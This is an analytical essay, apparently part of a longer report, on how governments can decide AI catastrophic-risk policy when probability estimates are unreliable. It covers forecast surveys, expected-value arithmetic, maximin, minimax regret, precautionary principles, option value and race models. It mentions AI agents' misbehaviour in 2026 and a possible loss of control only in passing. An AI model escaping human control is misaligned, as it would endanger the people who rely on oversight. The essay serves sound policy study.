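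Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, rejects the rule of assuming the worst until someone proves otherwise, because it would treat a pesticide that looks harmless in early tests as severely as one that looks carcinogenic. He still favours caution with transformative technologies. People could enjoy a technology for billions of years if it works, so a delay would lose little of the benefit, whereas a mistake might be permanent. He adds that too much caution could let less scrupulous people get ahead. His argument also has little force for patients who will die before a delayed cure arrives.

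### Is the risk from AI Pascalian?

The mugger's story has a probability of one in a quadrillion or less. Most people who worry about AI put the probability of catastrophe at 1% at least, and often much higher. They may be mistaken, but drivers, surgeons and insurers deal with smaller risks all the time, and taking those risks seriously requires no exotic decision theory.

Even a much less likely catastrophe doesn't necessarily dominate the sum. The philosopher Patrick Lin, interviewed in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), worried that a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001% would "break the formula" because the losses are so large. But that probability multiplied by 8 billion lives is 80 expected deaths, or $800 million if each life is valued at $10 million. That would justify a modest research programme but no drastic measures. The expected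 loss overwhelms the sum only if the calculation also includes an astronomical number of future lives.

The charge of Pascal's mugging is stronger against the difference that one measure or one person makes. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each person lowers it by one in a million. That is still more than the chance that an American's vote would decide the 2008 presidential election, which Gelman and two colleagues estimated at 1 in 60 million on average and about 1 in 10 million in the closest states. Few people call voting Pascalian, because small contributions to a large and realistic result add up, unlike payments to a mugger.

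The comparison holds only if the 10,000 people lower the risk. In the same interviews, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rightly said that attention should be proportional to its expected usefulness, not to the size of the risk. An advocate who can't show that a project makes AI safer can still claim that it removes a billionth of the risk and multiply that by a huge loss. No one could check such a claim, and a rival could make an equally good one for the opposite policy.

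The argument becomes Pascalian when the stakes include all the people who might ever live. If the future could hold a trillion trillion people, a project that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would save a million lives in expectation. Nobody can tell whether a project with so small an effect helps or harms. It is also far from certain that the future will be so large, and the higher the risk of extinction in the coming decades, the less likely such a future is. People who put that risk at 10% therefore have less reason than others to rely on such enormous numbers. They also have less need to, because a 10% chance of losing everyone now alive is an expected loss of 800 million lives.

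## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A 10% chance of losing everyone now alive would justify much precaution, but only if 10% is a reasonable estimate. Published estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several figures for p(doom), the popular name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, says 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20% and Amodei 10–25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says only that it is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, says 10–20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

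If Hinton is right, a government can't just put one of these numbers into the expected-cost formula. It needs better numbers or a way to decide without them.

### The case against the forecasts

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. They see only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, and think all three fail for AI extinction.

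Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these comparisons helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

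A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

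That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict many events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%.

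F is the better forecaster, but their scores would hardly differ. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), or the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If ε is G's minimum forecast (here 0.01), the two forecasters differ only on events with a probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Across all events, it is therefore proportional to ε² and ε³ respectively.

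Luck causes much larger differences. To detect an advantage of size d against that noise, we need a number of forecasts proportional to 1/d². This gives roughly

1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts for the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion for the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable. The number of forecasts needed is so large partly because the example has F and G forecast different events, of which only 1 in 100 is rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 questions would usually be enough to detect the exaggeration under the logarithmic score. F would expect about 5 of the events to happen, and G would expect 10. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. By the rule of three, about 300 would be enough to catch someone who gives a 1% chance to events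 that almost never happen.

A weaker form of the objection still holds. Someone who has accurately judged the chances of bank failures and dam collapses may still be bad at judging the chance of extinction from AI, and no one can check how accurate that forecast is in time to use the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. Some of this upward shift is justified, because a forecaster torn between 1% and 0.01% should report the average, about 0.5%.

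Their remaining argument is that in a liberal democracy, the state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models must be able to explain why, and citing a forecast of a 3% chance of catastrophe is not enough. This is a strong argument against restrictions but a very weak one against a testing programme, which limits few people's freedom.

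### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The essay's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph.

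The debate changed few participants' minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of the risk from every cause. In a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

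Newer surveys are mostly about disasters short of extinction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked them to answer separately for a world in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the 2022 answers on a catastrophe of that size.

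| Year and group | Outcome by 2100 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| 2022, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| 2022, AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 12% |
| 2022, superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% |
| 2026, experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2% |
| 2026, experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 10% |

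The experts of 2026 were no more pessimistic than those of 2022, although AI had improved very quickly in between. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so this doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same. For the years up to 2030 alone, the 2026 experts' medians were 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid.

Another 2026 survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10% between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. But the institute's panel gave no more than a one-in-four chance, by 2031, of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The risks may overlap a good deal,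 but the gap suggests that asking about dangers one at a time produces higher estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 short-term questions had resolved, and that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

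These results weaken one piece of advice in the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who uses the extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because forecasting specialists tend to predict better than experts in the subject. The superforecasters did worse than the AI experts at predicting AI progress. But someone who is wrong about progress isn't necessarily wrong about extinction, and the institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

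### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters answer that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and no one can check which. Numbers can still be misunderstood, but when Lina Khan called herself an optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15%, her listeners knew what she meant and could object.

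They add that governments need estimates of events with few precedents. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators still said Russia would not invade. The invasion began 13 days later. This example shows that a group can judge an unusual event well when evidence arrives every week. Evidence about human extinction from AI arrives more slowly, and wars have many more precedents.

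Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) partly concede Taleb's criticism that superforecasting, which Philip Tetlock's research made famous, is a poor guide to extreme events. They reply that it was meant to help intelligence analysts, not to predict such events, so it used questions whose answers would soon be known and aimed for many correct warnings with few false alarms. Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a threat to the whole system. A government could reasonably want both kinds of warning, but a good record at one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

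A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a more serious difficulty. The essay says that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, and asks governments for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restriction would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A testing programme may help in both cases, but anyone who rules out restriction altogether is also relying on an estimate.

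Another comment on the essay shows that people may be estimating different probabilities. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth and are sure that engineers will deflect it. The chance of an impact is then close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. The p in the break-even formula is the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing more. Forecasters who expect governments to intervene will give a lower figure, and few surveys separate the two probabilities.

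In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor do not attempt to put probabilities on their predictions, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a main goal of policy. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from failures, and say that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they contrasted this approach with "the false comfort of prediction". According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they still hold that estimates of AI risk lack the kind of data that insurers rely on.

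### When the argument itself may be wrong

Doubts about a probability can also make a danger look larger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

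The vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The second product is then one in a million, so the probability of the catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

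A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

They separate three sources of failure. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model built on the theory may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or the calculation may contain a slip, like the mix-up of imperial and metric units that cost NASA a Mars spacecraft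 in 1999. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are adequate, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

The main example comes from particle physics. The safety report for the Brookhaven accelerator, the machine that worried Posner, relied partly on an argument that the chance of creating planet-destroying matter was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit. The accelerator had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the anthropic shadow. Their corrected limit was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. Thomas's reasoning about survivors suggests that this flaw may have mattered less than it seemed.

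The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised fears that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes lawsuits to stop it, none of which led to a ruling on the merits because of jurisdictional obstacles. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the danger, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number as an estimate of the real risk.

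Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that it was, though they praised the physicists for using three independent arguments, all of which would have to fail before the Earth was in danger. The physicists argued that black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have made similar ones that we could rule out. If that was also wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

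One objection is that no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the method would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Another objection is that their own argument might be flawed. They reply that even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

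For AI, the formula gives reason to doubt extreme confidence in either direction. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind Yampolskiy's 99.99% is wrong, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability drops to 91%. An estimate of one in a million changes much more in proportion, rising to about 1 in 1,000 with the same 10% doubt and only a 1% risk if the reasoning is wrong. But the formula can't determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Arguments about AI are much more likely to be flawed than arguments about particle collisions, so the answer depends mostly on the risk if they are wrong, which someone has to guess.

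### Belief and plausibility

Another proposal is to stop asking for a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The other three could be either, so you know only that the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Giving the single number 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, would leave out that range.

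Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics known as evidence theory. An expert divides their confidence into three parts that add up to 1. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, which gives the three answers above.

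Two experts can therefore mean very different things when they estimate a 25% chance that AI causes extinction. One might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, like someone who knows that one side of a four-sided die is marked, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Another might have C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. This expert has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. More research would probably change the first expert's estimate little, but it could move the second expert's almost anywhere.

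The method can also show what people disagree about. Lohn notes that a group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a group that puts it at 0.1% could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics had much more evidence that AI is safe. They should then discuss the case for safety instead of the case for doom. He recommends that officials who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against catastrophe.

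Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on how the analyst treats conflicts between them. Lohn admits that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice at stating Belief than probability. The probability is also unstable when ignorance is very large. If the expert with C = 0.001 found enough evidence to raise C to 0.002, the probability would jump from 25% to 40%.

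Even so, the range can be enough for some decisions. With a single expert, we can treat Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper limits on the probability, though Lohn warns against doing so when experts conflict. The $10 billion programme from the first section breaks even at a probability of 0.1%, so it is worth its cost at every probability in the second expert's range. The trillion-dollar measure that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at 10%, which is inside the range, so we can't tell from this expert's evidence whether it is worth its cost.

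### Rules that need no probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases. To compare them, suppose AI is either dangerous or safe and no one can say which is likelier. If it is dangerous and governments do nothing, it causes $100 trillion in damage. Preparation costs $1 trillion and limits the damage to $70 trillion. Restriction costs $40 trillion in lost benefits and limits the damage to $10 trillion. These invented figures give the following total losses.

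| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100 trillion | 0 |
| Prepare | $71 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Restrict | $50 trillion | $40 trillion |

If we had a reliable probability of danger, the choice would be easy. Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when that probability is below 3.3%, preparation when it is between 3.3% and 65%, and restriction when it is above 65%.

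Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of $100 trillion for doing nothing, $71 trillion for preparation and $50 trillion for restriction, so restriction is the maximin choice. Preparation would be the choice if restriction let reckless developers take the lead and left $32 trillion of damage instead of $10 trillion, because the worst loss under restriction would then be $72 trillion.

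Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. If restriction cost $60 trillion instead of $40 trillion, its worst outcome would be $70 trillion, still $1 trillion better than preparation's. Someone following maximin would still choose restriction, although it would waste $59 trillion more than preparation if AI turned out to be safe. The economist John Harsanyi gave an everyday example in 1975. Under maximin, someone choosing between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the flight there might crash.

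The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is usually a bad rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends it only under four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
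- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller fails the test, since airlines' safety records are reliable and the better job matters a great deal.

With AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument helps to satisfy the condition about probabilities. If no one can estimate the risk, there is reason to consider maximin, which favours restriction in this example. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and the misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 makes a loss of control more realistic than it used to seem. People disagree most about how much the gains matter. Someone who shares Growiec and Prettner's view that further wealth adds little to human welfare may be willing to give them up. Patients waiting for a cure would not be willing, and neither would Amodei, so maximin isn't justified for them even if none of the probabilities can be trusted.

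### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a less pessimistic rule in 1951, called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the loss we suffer and the smallest loss we could have suffered if we had known the truth. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| | Regret if AI is dangerous | Regret if AI is safe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $50 trillion | 0 | $50 trillion |
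| Prepare | $21 trillion | $1 trillion | $21 trillion |
| Restrict | 0 | $40 trillion | $40 trillion |

This time preparation is best, because regret counts lost benefits as well as damage. If restriction cost $30 trillion instead of $40 trillion, its maximum regret would be $30 trillion and preparation's would rise to $31 trillion, so restriction would be best. Restriction would also be best if preparation hardly worked. Response plans are useless against extinction, for example, so preparation might leave the full $100 trillion of damage, which would raise its regret to $51 trillion.

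Minimax regret has a defect: an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose a government could also subsidise AI, gaining $60 trillion if it is safe and losing $115 trillion if it is dangerous. The maximum regrets become $60 trillion for doing nothing, $61 trillion for preparation, $65 trillion for the subsidy and $100 trillion for restriction. The rule now recommends doing nothing instead of preparing, although the outcomes of both are unchanged. Anyone who can add options can therefore influence the choice.

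### Steel's precautionary principle

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), tries to make the principle precise enough to apply without reliable probabilities. Each version has to specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate to the threat, which requires consistency, meaning that the same version of the principle doesn't also recommend against it, and efficiency, meaning that it is the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

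In the example, the principle might require a measure that reduces the damage by at least a quarter whenever there is a scientifically plausible way for something to cause a loss of $50 trillion or more. Restriction is consistent with this rule because it costs $40 trillion, which is below the threshold. Preparation is also consistent and reduces the damage by 30%, so it is the more efficient choice because it is $39 trillion cheaper. If the rule required cutting the damage by half, preparation would not be enough and the principle would select restriction. If the threshold were also lowered to $30 trillion, restriction would fail the consistency test, and there would be no acceptable precaution until someone proposed a cheaper or more effective one.

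| Rule | Choice | A change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, if the chance of danger is 10% | Prepare | Chance below 3.3% (do nothing) or above 65% (restrict) |
| Maximin | Restrict | Restriction leaves $32 trillion of damage, up from $10 trillion (prepare) |
| Minimax regret | Prepare | Restriction costs $30 trillion, down from $40 trillion (restrict) |
| Steel's principle | Prepare | The rule requires cutting the damage by half, up from a quarter (restrict) |

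The rules replace arguments about probability with arguments about losses and thresholds, which may be no easier to settle. They also still require some judgement of likelihood, since Gardiner has to decide which outcomes are realistic and Steel which mechanisms are plausible. A sceptic could defend doing nothing by arguing that an AI catastrophe is unrealistic and has no plausible mechanism. But that argument is also a judgement of likelihood, so someone who dismisses every forecast about AI can't consistently make it.

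### Does the principle forbid everything?

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Laws of Fear* (2005) argues that a strong version, which demands action against any possible harm even if the evidence is speculative, gives no guidance because every option, including inaction, might cause harm and is therefore forbidden. If a regulator approves a new drug too quickly, it may kill patients, but if it delays the drug, other patients may die waiting. Banning the insecticide DDT protects wildlife but can allow malaria to spread.

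A strong precautionary principle would likewise forbid both releasing a powerful AI model and holding it back. A government can't avoid this contradiction by doing nothing, because that allows the release.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They pay most attention to risks that come easily to mind, dislike losing what they have more than they value possible gains, and tend to assume that nature is benign. A film about murderous robots comes to mind more easily than a drug that was never invented. The same habits can also lead people to underestimate a disaster that has never happened, if they find it hard to imagine.

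Sunstein doesn't object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's. Steel argues for a useful middle ground between these versions and paralysis. Once the principle specifies a level of harm and a standard of evidence, many options no longer trigger it. A consistent principle can therefore require testing AI models without also forbidding it, since no one has described a plausible way for a testing programme to cause a disaster.

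Restriction is a harder case, because the result depends on the level of harm that triggers the principle. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to tens of millions of deaths. A principle triggered by a million deaths would then recommend against both unrestricted development and the halt, which is the problem Sunstein raised. If only extinction triggers it, a halt is acceptable unless it plausibly makes extinction more likely.

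Sunstein himself accepts a limited role for precaution. He proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle", under which governments may try to prevent the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. But he wants governments to count the costs of the precaution and check that it does not create catastrophic risks of its own.

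## Acting now or waiting for evidence

A government that weighs the downsides of a precaution, as Sunstein asks, may decide that it is better to wait. In a few years it might learn that the danger is imaginary and avoid those downsides entirely, or learn where the danger lies and adopt a smaller, better-aimed measure. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. This is the best argument for delay because even people who think AI may well be dangerous can accept it.

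### Preparing now or later

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case it will cause a loss of 1,000 (the units don't matter). Preparing costs 10 and halves the loss if the government does it now. The expected total cost is then 10 + 10% × 500 = 60, compared with 100 if the government never prepares.

Now suppose the truth will come out next year, before any damage occurs. A government that waits will spend the 10 only if AI turns out to be dangerous. If late preparation removes a share s of the loss, the expected total is

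10% × (10 + (1 − s) × 1,000) = 101 − 100s.

Waiting has a lower expected cost than acting now, which comes to 60, only if late preparation removes more than 41% of the loss. If it still removed half, waiting would cost 51. The saving of 9 is the option value, which equals the cost of the preparation itself multiplied by the 90% chance that it isn't needed. If late preparation removed only 20% of the loss, waiting would cost 81.

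In general, when acting now removes a share r of the loss, waiting is better if

s > r − (1 − p) × C / (p × L).

The table applies this to a loss of 1,000 that early action would halve.

| Chance of danger (p) | Cost of the measure (C) | Waiting is better if late action removes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 49% |
| 10% | 10 | 41% |
| 3% | 10 | 18% |
| 10% | 40 | 14% |

Option value is therefore a strong argument for postponing expensive measures against unlikely dangers, but a weak one for postponing cheap measures against likely dangers. Acting late could also be better than acting early, as Amodei expected in 2023. If learning more about the danger let a government prevent 60% of the loss, waiting would cost only 41.

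The example is generous to waiting in one respect. It assumes that the truth arrives free of charge and in time to be useful.

### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be reluctant to do anything irreversible in the meantime. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Suppose a government could flood a valley for a dam. A dam built now is worth 100, while the preserved valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 180, an average of 90. If the government had to make a final choice now, building would be better on average. But if it can wait to learn the valley's value, it can keep the valley if it is worth 180 and otherwise build a late dam worth 80. Waiting is then worth 130 on average.

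The effect seems to favour holding back on AI. A company can switch off a model running on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded, and nobody can reverse extinction.

It can also favour leaving AI alone, because precautions can be hard to reverse too. Robert Pindyck made this point about climate policy, where a society that spends heavily on cutting emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. In the AI example, suppose the government could recover 8 of the 10 it spent on preparation if the danger proved imaginary, perhaps by moving the staff to other work. Preparing now would then cost 52.8 on average, and waiting would be better only if late preparation removed more than 48% of the loss. If instead the programme could never be closed and ended up costing 30, waiting would be better if late preparation removed more than 23% of the loss.

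The irreversibility effect favours whichever step is easier to undo, which could be acting now or waiting. It also gives a government that acts early a reason to choose measures that expire unless the legislature renews them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for evidence helps only if people get it while they can still act on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that this usually happens. He argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are cheap to correct.

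*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet's history to argue for building safety in early. Engineers designed the first networks for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were documenting computer crimes and calling for better security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant only to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained as the internet grew into a commercial network.

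Stricter rules in 1976 might still have been unwise, even though the security was poor. The same open design let people attach new machines and services without asking permission, and officials trying to make it safe might have removed much of what later made it valuable.

### Adopting a risky technology gradually

A government can also choose an intermediate speed. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not return to their old methods. Because society learns about the risk over time, the best policy in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if the risk looks lower. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly,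 because a disaster would destroy more. Companies in the model, left to themselves, adopt the technology too quickly when other people would bear part of the damage.

This result depends on people learning about AI by waiting. If they learn mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows the learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning. Their model has one developer, who can increase the scale of the technology but can't reduce it afterward. Increasing the scale reveals benefits and dangers but risks locking in a harmful technology. Waiting postpones the gains but reveals some side effects that take time to appear.

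Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit that changes with the evidence. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given only what regulators know, and forbids the developer to go faster. The developer may go more slowly, and society should welcome that choice because the developer gains more from success and suffers less from failure than society does. They prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the developer privately knows. Of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

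Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains that the regulator shouldn't simply ask the developer how dangerous the technology is, because a company that wants to proceed has little incentive to report its doubts truthfully. It recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a firm limit on the amount of experimentation.

Both policies require the regulator to measure how far the technology has advanced, which is difficult with AI. They also leave out competition between countries, and a regulator can't impose a speed limit on a rival abroad.

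### When a rival won't wait

Companies normally have a good reason to postpone a risky investment, because a mistake would cost them money. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reason disappears in a race to build AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying the AI, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss that each rival suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

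Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

A catastrophe would harm both rivals equally, so the loss cancels out when a rival compares the two lines. Going first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

For example, let I be $1 trillion, D $100 trillion and π 90%. Each rival would rather go first if the prize exceeds $1.1 trillion. But the leader's expected payoff from deployment is positive only if the prize exceeds $12.2 trillion, and the two rivals' combined expected payoff is positive only if it exceeds $23.3 trillion. Between $1.1 trillion and $12.2 trillion, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each rival would deploy an AI that it expects to leave it worse off. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, they would still deploy for any prize above $1.1 trillion, but the leader's expected payoff would be negative for any prize below $112 trillion.

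The loss D cancels because Tan assumes that if one country holds back, the other will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. If one country's restraint made the other more willing to wait, or gave researchers time to make AI safer, it would reduce the risk and D would matter again. Tan acknowledges a contrary result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they model rivals who have not yet started racing.

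In Tan's model, a limited disaster would persuade the rivals to slow down only if it led governments to change the payoffs. The disaster might make everyone raise their estimate of D, but a higher D has no effect on when the rivals deploy, or could even make them deploy sooner if each thinks itself more careful than the other. A rival that believed its own AI had a 90% chance of being safe and its competitor's only 85% would want to go first even if winning were worth nothing.

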